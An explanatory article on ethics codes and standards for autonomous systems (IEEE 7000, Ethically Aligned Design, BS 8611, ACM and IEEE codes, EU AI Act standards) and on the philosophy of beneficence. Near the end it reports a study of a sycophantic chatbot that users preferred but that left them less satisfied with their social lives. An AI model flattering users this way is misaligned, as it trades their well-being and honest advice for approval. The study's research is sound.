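# Duties to benefit humanity and the environment in design codes for autonomous systems

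## What design codes for autonomous systems are and what force they have

Design codes are statements by professional societies and standards bodies about how engineers ought to design systems. The shortest are a page long, while *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2019 statement of principles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), runs to nearly three hundred pages. IEEE, the world's largest technical professional society, uses the term autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS) for robots, self-driving vehicles and software that act or decide with little human intervention. Most engineering standards deal with interoperability, function, safety and trade. The codes for A/IS add a duty to design systems that benefit people and, in several cases, the natural environment.

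IEEE 7000, a standard for design teams, gives the example of a manufacturer building a care robot for a nursing home. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later adopted the standard and reissued it under the general title *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). Design codes differ in kind, so what the robot's designers would learn from one depends a good deal on which code they consult.

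### Four kinds of document

Professional societies write codes of ethics for individuals. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its present code in 2018, and IEEE revised its own in 2020. Typically a committee drafts the text, members comment on it and the society's governing body adopts it. An engineer takes on the duties by joining, and the society's heaviest sanction is to end her membership. Because these codes cover a whole working life, they offer little guidance on any particular machine. The drafters of IEEE 7000 describe the IEEE code as generally applicable but without specific requirements for system design. The ISO/IEC/IEEE text of their own standard contains no guidance on an engineer's personal judgements and no advice for whistleblowers, so an engineer who believes that a care robot should not ship has to look to the code of ethics for her duty.

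*Ethically Aligned Design* is a statement of eight general principles, followed by chapters of issues and recommendations for designers, companies and governments. A volunteer programme called the IEEE Global Initiative wrote it outside IEEE's procedure for standards. The group published drafts in December 2016 and December 2017 and received more than five hundred pages of comments. The number of participants is unclear. The document mentions "hundreds of global experts" in one place and more than a thousand in another, while the Cambridge research centre CSER, some of whose staff contributed, wrote of thousands in *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019). The first principle was headed "Human Benefit" in an early version of the *General Principles* chapter and "Human Rights" by 2019. Chapters on autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety and beneficence of artificial general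 intelligence missed the first edition for reasons of timing.

IEEE 7000 is a process standard, so it prescribes steps for an organisation to follow and leaves the properties of the product open. The care-robot team could learn from it whom to consult, what to write down and who has to approve it, but not whether the robot should bathe a resident who would rather have a nurse. The drafters state that their processes do not prescribe what is ethical or unethical. They also state that the standard works best where the setting is known, as with the care robot or a chat system for medical advice, and less well for a computer chip or a general camera system that buyers may put to any use. By that reasoning, a language model sold for every purpose would fit the standard badly, though a product built on the model for one purpose could fit well.

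IEEE 7000 was developed through a more formal process than *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE authorised the project in June 2016 and approved the standard five years later (IEEE, 2021). The published text lists 43 people in the working group and 77 in the group that voted on the draft, 18 of whom had also helped to write it. All were unpaid volunteers, and IEEE describes their expertise as scientific, academic and industrial. Nursing-home residents, for example, would take part in such a process only if they volunteered. The standard leaves it to each project to involve the people its system will affect.

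The British Standards Institution (BSI), the United Kingdom's national standards body, publishes the fourth kind of document, a hazard guide. *BS 8611* (BSI, 2023) describes "ethical hazards" of robots and gives guidance on removing them or reducing the risk. An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm, which BSI takes to include psychological and social harm as well as physical injury. The guide is for designers, managers, operators and firms that integrate robots into larger systems, and it leaves ordinary safety engineering to existing safety standards. Of the four documents, only this one starts from the robot. A designer can check the care robot against each hazard on its list.

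### Shall, should and may

Standards bodies use a few ordinary verbs in fixed senses. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE text, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation has to meet without deviation to conform. "Should" marks a recommended course that leaves others open. "May" marks permission, and "can" marks possibility. The drafters use "must" only for unavoidable situations, not for requirements. Notes contain no requirements.

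If the care-robot team skips a step that carries a "shall", it loses the right to claim conformity with IEEE 7000, but the standard sets no other penalty. The team can skip a "should" step and still claim conformity. IEEE also uses this distinction to classify its publications. IEEE 7010, its 2020 document on measuring well-being, is a "recommended practice", a type based on "should".

*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) breaks the pattern by using "shall" in a document that only offers guidance. Seven of its eight principles use the word, including the principle that creators "shall adopt increased human well-being as a primary success criterion". Yet IEEE's catalogue lists the document as a white paper, and the text presents its recommendations for governments, businesses and the public to consider. A notice at the front says that the views are the authors' and not necessarily IEEE's. The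 board of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed the document, but it too offered the text "for consideration and guidance". The seven "shalls" are therefore moral imperatives worded like the requirements of a standard, and ignoring them does not make anyone non-conformant. The eighth principle, on transparency, says that the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable". Read as standards language, this would make transparency the only optional principle, which the committee can hardly have meant. Its members were probably not using the verbs in the technical sense.

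### What binds anyone

Use of an IEEE standard is "wholly voluntary", according to the notices at the front of IEEE 7000. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, borrow a few ideas from it, or follow all of it and say so. The manufacturer has no real exposure until it publicly claims conformity, when customers and journalists can hold it to that claim. IEEE does not police such claims. It supplies its standards "as is", does not test the soundness of the judgements in them, and warns that using IEEE 7000 cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the outcome depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people using it.

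In certification, an outside assessor checks a company's claim. By the time *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared in 2019, IEEE had launched a certification programme for A/IS, with Ali Hessami, who also chaired the IEEE 7000 working group, as its vice-chair. The programme, later named IEEE CertifAIEd, assesses systems against IEEE's own criteria on matters such as transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and companies choose whether to apply. *Ethically Aligned Design* went further, calling for qualified agencies to certify A/IS with public authorities taking part or in control, as happens with other technical systems before they go into use.

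A contract can turn a voluntary code into an obligation. If the nursing home's purchase order requires conformity with IEEE 7000, the manufacturer must follow the standard's steps, and an auditor can check the records. For a buyer with some bargaining power, this is probably the most direct way to make a code binding, and it requires no change in the law.

Legislators can also refer to standards, and IEEE expects them to. But it warns that complying with one of its standards does not amount to complying with any regulation. A standard has legal effect only if a law gives it that effect.

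### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives legal effect to technical standards. The Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. The Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains, and if it does, submits a reference to the standard for publication in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities start by assuming the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate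 that they meet the requirements.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they asked JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, a step they called exceptional in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025).

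The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones the high-risk rules and cites the late standards as one reason. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

Only one harmonised standard was in place by late October 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links to Article 17 of the Act. The other standards are still in development. JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how the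 standards fit together, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. According to StandICT.eu's summary, the guide will contain no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity, so a document does not gain that legal effect merely by coming from JTC 21.

Following IEEE 7000, *Ethically Aligned Design* or BS 8611 gives the care-robot manufacturer no presumption of conformity under the Act. If the robot counts as a medical device, any high-risk AI in it stays under the Act. If it counts as machinery, the 2026 amendment moves it largely out of the Act and into the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission has to add matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Either way, European law gives force to standards that protect people from risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and attacks by outsiders. The requirements behind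 those standards include no duty to make the residents' lives better.

Groups outside industry also take part in this work. The European Trade Union Confederation reported in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* that it attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting, and the consumer organisation ANEC helped with EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The openness of the process is still in dispute. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant writing a report on AI standardisation questioned the Commission in winter 2024–25 about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission for more transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

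### Dates and present state

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A workshop of the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) draws up five principles of robotics |
| 2016 | BSI publishes BS 8611; IEEE authorises work on IEEE 7000 and releases the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* |
| 2018 | ACM adopts its present code of ethics |
| March 2019 | IEEE publishes *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition |
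| 2020 | IEEE revises its code of ethics and publishes IEEE 7010 |
| September 2021 | IEEE publishes IEEE 7000 |
| November 2022 | ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 |
| 2023 | BSI revises BS 8611 |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the Act's high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard under the Act takes effect |

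The main texts have changed little since they appeared. The 2021 edition of IEEE 7000 is still active. IEEE reviews every standard at least once every ten years, so this one is due for review by 2031. As of June 2024, its working group had no open revision project. For the 2023 edition of BS 8611, BSI reworked one table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks, and otherwise made only editorial corrections.

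In 2019 the Global Initiative expected further editions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. In August 2026 IEEE's catalogue still listed the first edition and listed no active project alongside it. The programme continues as the Global Initiative 2.0, under a plan its executive committee agreed in 2023. IEEE lists its aims as exploring standards for generative AI, producing toolkits for industry and government, building a community of "AI Safety Champions" and making the IEEE 7000 series better known. The group also plans a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", which is meant to argue for building safety into AI systems from the outset rather than merely mitigating risks. As of October 2026 the programme's page still described that report as future work and listed no publications.

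## What the codes mean by a duty to benefit humanity

Philosophers distinguish beneficence, which means doing good for others, from non-maleficence, which means not harming them. A care robot satisfies non-maleficence if it never injures or distresses anyone, but it satisfies beneficence only if it makes the residents' lives better. When an engineering document uses the phrase "for the benefit of humanity", the detailed wording often amounts to a duty not to do harm, although readers will probably expect a duty to do good.

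### Beneficence and its neighbours

Cullity's *Beneficence* (2007) defines beneficence as appropriately furthering other people's welfare, with their welfare as the motive. By that definition, a manufacturer who builds an excellent care robot purely for money is not beneficent. Design codes leave out motives, probably rightly, since an auditor can find out what a robot does for residents but not why the manufacturer built it.

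*Distributive Justice and Beneficence* defines a person as benefiting when she ends up better off than she would otherwise have been. If a nursing home buys a robot instead of hiring two more nurses, the robot benefits residents only if it helps them more than those nurses would have. The standard is much lower if the home would have hired nobody.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes beneficence as a continuum from obligations to ideals. It runs from small obligations, such as helping a stranger through a heavy door, through strict ones, such as aiding an injured person in the next seat, to heroic sacrifice, which nobody can demand. Falling short of an ideal, unlike failing to meet an obligation, is not a moral fault. Philosophers disagree about where on the continuum obligation stops. Bernard Gert placed that point very early,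 arguing that morality forbids causing harm and that helping people is admirable but optional unless one's role requires it.

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who made beneficence one of their four principles of medical ethics, distinguish specific beneficence, owed to particular people such as one's children or patients, from general beneficence, which extends to everyone. *Beneficence, Justice, and Health Care* (Kelleher 2014) defends this distinction and adds that only specific beneficence gives the other person a claim to be helped. A child can demand her parent's care. But if explorers found a billion intelligent creatures on Venus, an example Kelleher takes from Thomas Pogge, people on Earth might have good reason to help them, yet the Venusians could not complain of a broken obligation if no help came. A duty to benefit "humanity" appears to be general, so it's hard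 to say who could complain if an engineer ignored it.

Philosophers also distinguish perfect duties from imperfect ones. An imperfect duty of beneficence requires a person to help substantially over her lifetime, relative to her means, but lets her choose when and whom to help. A perfect duty leaves no such choice, and the usual example is the duty to rescue someone in serious danger when the rescuer would sacrifice little. A person's role can also remove the choice. Cullity points out that a nurse may not pick which of her patients to look after.

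According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rules of non-maleficence are prohibitions on causing harm that everyone must follow impartially, and they often justify legal penalties. Rules of beneficence require action, allow some partiality and rarely justify punishing anyone. The EU AI Act's requirements concern risks, so they fit the pattern of non-maleficence.

Engineers have a rule to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount". This rule sets priorities, so if a client wants to ship a robot with a faulty gripper, the public's safety outranks the client's wishes. The rule adds little where nothing threatens the public. The American Society of Agricultural and Biological Engineers (ASABE) includes the paramount rule in its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, along with a separate principle of using knowledge and skill "for the enhancement of human welfare". The second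 clause would be redundant if "paramount" already covered it. In its model code, the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO, 2023) gives protecting the public as the primary purpose of such codes, although it also asks engineers to create solutions for a sustainable future.

Beneficence also differs from maximising total utility. Nearly all the design codes treat benefit as one principle among several, so an engineer who follows them may reject the design with the highest total utility because it is dishonest or unfair. For John Stuart Mill, beneficence is the only basic principle. The right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over unhappiness, summed over everybody it affects, and rights and duties matter only through their effect on that sum.

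### The wording of the ACM and IEEE codes

Under Principle 1.1 of the ACM code (2018), computing professionals should "contribute to society and to human well-being", and all people are stakeholders in computing. Principle 1.2 is "Avoid harm", so 1.1 must require more than that. The guidance under 1.1 includes an obligation of computing professionals "to use their skills for the benefit of society", which is a clear statement of beneficence.

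The guidance then becomes less clear. It calls minimising the negative consequences of computing "an essential aim", which is non-maleficence again. It also encourages professionals to do unpaid work for the public good, which suggests an ideal rather than an obligation. A single principle therefore contains an obligation to benefit people, a duty to limit harm and an encouragement to be generous, and readers have to work out which sentence expresses which. The only firm instruction about distribution is that the less advantaged should have more attention and priority when the interests of groups conflict.

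ACM's previous code gave 1.1 almost the same heading as the 2018 code, but explained it first as an obligation to protect fundamental human rights. The 2018 drafters put benefit first and made promoting rights a part of it. Writing about the update in Communications of the ACM, they described a professional who promotes good while staying within constraints such as honesty and not causing harm.

Principle 3.1, which applies especially to people in leading positions, reads, "Ensure that the public good is the central concern during all professional computing work." Under its guidance, the public good should be an explicit consideration at every stage from research to disposal. This mostly requires people to consider the public good, so a manager who discusses it at each stage, records the discussion and ships a mediocre product has arguably followed the guidance. The preamble is more ambitious,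 calling the public good "always the primary consideration". An earlier draft (ACM, 2017) was even blunter, stating that computing professionals "must always support the public good", where the adopted text has "consistently supporting".

The ACM booklet gives an example of how a duty to benefit people goes beyond meeting a technical specification. A reading app lets people with poor sight enlarge the text, as its specification requires, but the instructions are in tiny print. The chairs of ACM's ethics committee call the app an ethical failure even though it meets the technical requirement. Nobody is injured, but the people the feature was meant for get no benefit from it.

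The first canon of the IEEE code commits members "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This is stronger than the version IEEE's board approved in November 2013, which committed members only to accept responsibility for making decisions consistent with public safety, health and welfare. A decision can be consistent with public welfare while serving some other end, but if welfare is paramount, members must put it first when it conflicts with that end.

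Neither version of the IEEE code contains a general clause on producing benefit. Under the present canon, members should "strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices", and under the next clause they should improve public understanding of technologies, including intelligent systems. The words beside "welfare", "safety" and "health", and the following clauses on privacy and danger all suggest that it means protecting people, though it could be read as a positive duty to benefit them. An engineer could therefore follow the whole code while spending a career on safe, honest work that does little to help anyone. This is a little odd, since IEEE describes itself as "dedicated to advancing technology for the benefit of humanity".

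### From "Human Benefit" to "human beneficence within human rights"

*Ethically Aligned Design* began with a principle called "Human Benefit", but the principle had little to do with benefiting people. In the IEEE chapter of December 2016, the question under that heading was how to ensure that AI and autonomous systems do not infringe human rights. The recommendations concerned safety, oversight, accident investigation and ways to turn legal obligations into technical ones. The IEEE summary of the same draft already referred to the "Principle of Human Rights", so the later change of title mostly made the principle's name match its content.

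The committee's list of aims included the positive duty to "prioritize the maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment". Another aim, listed before it, was to embody the highest ideals of human rights. The drafters gave no rule for cases where the two conflict.

In the second draft, IEEE kept the first principle negative, requiring only that systems not infringe internationally recognised rights, and added a separate principle on well-being. IEEE strengthened both principles in the 2019 edition. Creators and operators now have to "respect, promote, and protect" human rights, which requires more than not infringing them, and increased well-being is a primary criterion of success. IEEE also changed the opening aim to "embody the highest ideals of human beneficence within human rights" and removed the word "maximum" from the aim on benefit.

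The word "within" settles a conflict between human rights and maximum benefit that the 2016 list left open. Suppose the care robot's cameras record residents in their bedrooms, and pooling the recordings would improve fall detection for thousands of people in other homes, but some residents refuse. A designer told to seek the maximum benefit could decide that the gains outweigh the residents' discomfort and pool the recordings anyway. If she is told to do good within human rights, she has to respect the refusal, however large the gain, and look for the best remaining design. She might recruit volunteers or train the system on staged falls.

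The limit also restricts well-meant interference. A robot that blocks the front door would prevent some falls, which its maker could honestly call a benefit. Philosophers call overriding someone's choice for her own good paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few would accept it unless it averts a substantial harm or loss, is likely to work, does more good than it risks and restricts the person as little as possible. Blocking the door does not meet the last condition if an alarm would be enough.

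The change probably made less difference in practice than its wording implies. The 2016 committee put human rights first among its aims, and it is hard to imagine its members approving the bedroom recordings. The 2019 text also has no guidance for cases where two rights conflict, or where a design breaches no right but does very little good. The committee concedes that interpretations of human rights may change, and that coding those rights directly into a system may be difficult or impossible. The limit does rule out the purely utilitarian reading that "maximum benefit" had suggested.

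### Who owes the duty, to whom and how much

IEEE's 2016 summary worded the duty as one on the machines themselves, saying that AI and autonomous systems "have to behave in a way that is beneficial to people". The 2019 edition says that systems "must be developed and should operate" beneficially, which brings in the people who develop them. The UK research council EPSRC's principles of robotics, from the 2010 workshop, were firmer and put every duty on the people who design, make and use robots. They state that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The duties concern weapons, law, safety, deception and responsibility, and do not include a duty to do good.

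| Text | Who owes the duty | To whom | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM 1.1 | Computing professionals, singly and together | All people, with priority for the less advantaged | Some benefit, of no stated amount |
| ACM 3.1 | Computing professionals, especially leaders | Users, customers, colleagues and others affected | The public good is the central concern in all work |
| IEEE code, first canon | IEEE members | The public | Safety, health and welfare outrank other aims |
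| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2016 aims | No one in particular | Humanity and the natural environment | The maximum |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019 | Creators for well-being; creators and operators for rights | All people | Well-being is one primary criterion, within human rights |
| EPSRC principles | Designers, makers and users | People whom robots could harm or deceive | No duty of benefit |

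In the 2019 edition, "creators" are those who design and manufacture a system, whether an individual engineer or the firm that employs her. "Operators" are people with expertise in using it. The principle on well-being places a duty only on creators, but whether a care robot improves residents' lives also depends heavily on the nursing home. A robot that carries laundry benefits residents if the nurses spend the time they save with them, but it may leave residents lonelier than before if the home cuts the nurses' hours instead.

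Putting the duty on individuals has a similar weakness, because a junior engineer rarely decides what her employer builds. The firm decides, but philosophers and business ethicists disagree about whether firms owe beneficence to anyone. Johnson & Johnson claims in its credo to be responsible to the communities it works in and to the world community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many writers in business ethics consider obligations on that scale misguided or overstated and would call them ideals instead.

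It is also hard to say who should benefit. The IEEE committee wanted advances to serve all people, and not solely a small group, one nation or a corporation. A sensible reading is that no group should capture the benefits of the technology as a whole. A stricter reading would rule out a hearing aid for one rare condition, which the committee surely did not intend. But preventing such capture is a duty for governments and industries more than for the designer of one product.

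Surveys suggest that writers of AI guidelines find it easier to agree on avoiding harm than on doing good. For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 documents from governments, companies, professional bodies and others, and found non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60 and beneficence (doing good) in 41. The documents that mentioned beneficence seldom defined it, and the intended beneficiaries ranged from customers to "humanity" and all sentient creatures. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues covered 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), but they counted the two principles together, so their survey cannot show whether beneficence had become more common. Both surveys predate the EU AI Act, and their counts record only whether a document mentions a principle, not how much weight the document gives it.

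### Do engineers owe strangers a benefit?

The drafters of codes usually state the duty without arguing for it. The ACM code and the statements around it do contain the parts of an argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers' work has large effects on people who have no say in it.
2. Engineers understand the systems that produce these effects better than anyone else.
3. The public trusts engineers and gives their profession a special position.
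4. Therefore engineers owe the public a positive benefit, and not only protection from harm.

The claim about large effects is true of the profession. The ACM code opens with the sentence "Computing professionals' actions change the world", and its drafters cite pacemakers, insulin pumps and software that helps decide whom to hire or punish. The claim is less clearly true of each engineer. Someone who maintains billing software for a chain of gyms has little effect on the world. Large effects on their own also support only a duty of care, not a duty to benefit. The driver of a petrol tanker must drive carefully because she could kill hundreds of people, but that doesn't mean she must benefit the towns along her route.

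Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, wrote of programmers in The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* that "Nobody else understands the systems as well." That is a very good reason for engineers to warn people about dangers. It is a weaker reason for putting them in charge of doing good, because knowing how a care robot works is different from knowing what makes an old person's day worthwhile. Cullity draws a comparison with financial advisers, who should tell a client what serves her financial interests but whose job isn't to tell her how to live. Engineers' knowledge of systems that learn is also limited, as the ACM drafters recognise when they ask for frequent reassessment of any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict.

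Still, knowledge combined with opportunity can create a strict duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out conditions under which many philosophers would accept an obligation to help a stranger: the stranger faces a serious loss, the helper's action is necessary and likely to prevent it, and the burden on the helper is small and less than the benefit. Suppose an engineer notices that the care robot's sensors already detect when a resident has fallen, but the software discards the signal. She could turn it into an alarm with an afternoon's work. All the conditions hold, and it would be wrong for her not to make the change. But this duty covers only serious harm that can be prevented with little burden, so it does not require her to make pleasant lives more pleasant.

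Trust is the most promising of the three premises, since it is how other professions come to owe people a benefit. Cullity argues that people who present themselves as nurses or lawyers offer to serve some part of others' welfare, and that others are then entitled to expect it. In *General Ethical Principles?*, Tapper and Millett connect professional beneficence with the monopoly a profession holds, and they say its members should not exploit their position, should do some unpaid work and should pass on what they know. Engineers fit this model only partly. Some are licensed, but in most countries anyone may write software. The nursing-home resident has neither met nor chosen the engineer, whose client is the manufacturer. Brent Mittelstadt bases a wider criticism of AI principles on this contrast with medicine.

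A published code may itself supply part of the missing basis for a duty to benefit others. Kelleher quotes the philosopher Robert Audi on the view that people owe beneficence only if they freely take it on, by a promise or other commitment. When a professional society announces that its members will use their skills for the public's benefit, it makes something like a promise, and members who join on those terms have taken it on. Even Gert could accept a duty of this kind, since he allowed that roles create duties, but he and his co-authors objected to calling such duties beneficence. Putting the varied duties of a profession under one general principle, they wrote, was "to substitute a slogan for substance". Kelleher replies that there can be several specific principles of beneficence without a master principle. For a designer this is partly a dispute about names, but the warning about slogans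 is fair, because a promise to benefit everyone in no particular way is hard to keep or break.

In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), the philosopher Michael Davis treats a code as an agreement that members of a profession make with one another. An engineer who wants to refuse a dangerous shortcut is in a stronger position if her employer knows that any other engineer would refuse it too. If she accepts the protection of her colleagues' compliance but ignores the code herself, she takes unfair advantage of them. In the ACM booklet, Pancake likewise calls the code "a contract among ourselves as professionals", but adds that it is also a public statement of responsibilities to society.

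Davis gives a convincing reason to obey a code, but his account supports a duty of benefit only where members have agreed to one. ACM members have agreed to contribute to human well-being, but IEEE members, judging by their code of ethics, have not. The account also works best for duties that employers press engineers to break. Employers often press for shortcuts on safety, and a common rule helps engineers resist. Such a rule would help much less against an employer who wants to make a trivial product, because few engineers would expect their colleagues to refuse the job.

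The remaining objection is that the duty demands too much. If the public good is "always the primary consideration", an engineer at an advertising company should perhaps leave for a laboratory working on malaria, and then leave that job when more useful work turns up. Peter Singer once defended a principle about as demanding, that wealthy people should give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. Critics replied that this erases the distinction between obligation and heroism, and Singer later suggested a public standard of around a tenth of income. Liam Murphy argues instead that each person owes only the share that would be enough if everyone did their part, and need not make up for those who do nothing.

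Either answer could still support a duty for engineers if the duty is imperfect, meaning that an engineer should do a fair amount of good with her skills over her career but may choose where. Such a duty is plausible and fits the ACM guidance on unpaid work well, but it does not settle what she must do about the product she is working on now. The argument from effects, knowledge and trust therefore supports strict duties of care and easy rescue and, for those who have promised to do good, a looser duty to do some, but it does not show that every system must make people's lives better.

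### Two hard cases

A warehouse robot might let a retailer dismiss 200 workers and pass the savings on to its customers. If four million customers each save £5 a year and each worker loses £25,000 in the first year, the customers gain £20 million that year and the workers lose £5 million, a net gain in money. A utilitarian would count happiness instead, and a pound usually matters more to someone who has just lost her wages. If it matters more than four times as much to the workers as to the customers, the robot does more harm than good. The 2016 aim of "maximum benefit" leads to this calculation, but nobody knows exactly how much more a pound matters to the workers.

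Under the ACM code, designers must do more than add up benefits and harms. They must give priority to the needs of less advantaged people. Dismissed warehouse workers are likely to be less advantaged than the average customer, although some customers are also poor and gain from lower prices. If cutting jobs is part of the system's purpose, its designers probably also fall under Principle 1.2, which requires them to justify an intended harm and keep it as small as possible. They could still build the robot, but they would have to limit the harm, for example by introducing it more slowly or funding retraining. Under Principle 3.3, leaders should enhance the quality of working life, which helps the remaining workers more than those who are dismissed.

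The IEEE code mentions employment only to forbid injuring it "by false or malicious actions", and an honest sale of a working robot is neither. Its paramount clause covers the welfare of the public, which includes both workers and customers, so it gives neither group priority. The human rights limit in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) is somewhat relevant, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to work and to protection against unemployment. But a right to work is not a right to keep a particular job, and states are mostly responsible for protecting it, so the limit would probably not rule out the robot. The designers would still have to make increased well-being, including that of the workers, a main criterion of success.

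Defining benefit as a comparison creates a further difficulty. If a competitor would sell the retailer a similar robot next month, the workers will lose their jobs whatever this team does. The designers could then say they have harmed nobody, but by the same reasoning they have benefited nobody, because the customers would have had lower prices anyway. A firm cannot fairly use one baseline for the harm and another for the benefit.

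A desk robot that nods whenever its owner speaks might be safe, record nothing, and have no use. Its maker would satisfy non-maleficence, and also the IEEE code unless the battery and packaging count against the clause on sustainable development. Whether the maker satisfies ACM 1.1 depends on the kind of duty it imposes. If the duty is imperfect, an engineer may spend a few months on the robot and do good elsewhere, but she would fail in that duty if she spent her whole career on such gadgets. Principle 3.1 applies to all professional work, so her manager must still consider the public good, though perhaps only briefly.

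*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) is the strictest of the three because it applies the duty to the development of each system, not to a designer's career. Each system's creators have to aim to increase well-being, and a worthless gadget would fail that requirement. The designer could reply that the robot makes people smile. Cullity notes that most philosophers' lists of what makes a life go well include enjoyment, so an owner who laughs at the robot every morning has gained something. But some owners may throw it in a drawer after a week and gain almost nothing, and the maker would have to find out how its customers' lives went after they bought the robot to know which outcome is typical.

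## Human well-being as the measure of success

Designers can aim to benefit people only once someone has decided what counts as a benefit. In *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), IEEE chose human well-being as the standard, meaning how well people's lives go for them. In 2020 it published IEEE 7010, a method for measuring well-being. Engineers often call designs with this aim "human-centred", but they also use the term for designs that suit the user and for designs that people can control. A system can have one of these qualities without the others.

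### Three senses of "human-centred"

In ergonomics, the study of how people and equipment fit together, a human-centred system is one that suits its user. ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design, sets out a process for making one. Designers study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, involve users throughout, and revise the design after testing it with them. The process aims for usability, meaning that particular users can achieve their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. ISO preferred "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it, but its definition of usability still refers to the users' goals. ISO/TR 9241-810, a technical report from 2020, applies ergonomics to robots and to intelligent and autonomous systems.

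In debates about AI, "human-centred" often means under human control. IEEE recommends that autonomous and intelligent systems "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control". A nurse who can stop a care robot at any moment has this kind of control, whether or not the robot benefits the residents.

"Human-centric" can also mean good for people at large. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* uses the term this way in its introduction, which calls for systems that serve humanity's values and names flourishing as the ultimate goal.

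An automatic dialler for a fraudulent charity could be pleasant to use and entirely under its operator's control, but bad for everyone it calls. Emergency braking in a car protects pedestrians, but it does so by acting before the driver can decide anything. A machine that dispenses the right pills but has a confusing menu is good for patients and under the nurses' control, but hard for the nurses to use.

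A companion chatbot is a harder case because it may fail a user who freely chooses to use it and enjoys the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

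In a separate trial, the same researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. Afterwards, users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral version (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with other people as before, but the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. The effect on satisfaction was small, and flattery did not change users' general mood. The researchers had also chosen dilemmas in which flattery was likely to do harm. Still, a designer who followed users' preferences would have released the version that left them slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

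### Principle 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*

Principle 2 requires creators to adopt increased human well-being as "a primary success criterion". IEEE argues that nobody can demonstrate that a technology benefits humanity without defining and measuring the benefit. Developers usually count only the harms they avoid and the gains in productivity and growth, which they measure by profit, consumption or gross domestic product. But systems can be legal, profitable and safe "yet not positively contribute to human and environmental well-being". IEEE therefore concludes that designers should treat well-being as an outcome in its own right and use the best widely accepted measures of it.

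IEEE is surely right that a system can be legal, profitable and safe without improving human well-being. The nodding desk robot could be such a system. IEEE then infers that technologies made with good intentions can have "dramatic negative consequences" for mental health and autonomy if their makers ignore well-being. This doesn't follow, because doing no good is different from doing harm, and a product that wrecked people's mental health would be safe only in a narrow sense. IEEE needs only the more modest point that a company tracking just injuries and revenue will not find out whether its customers' lives have improved.

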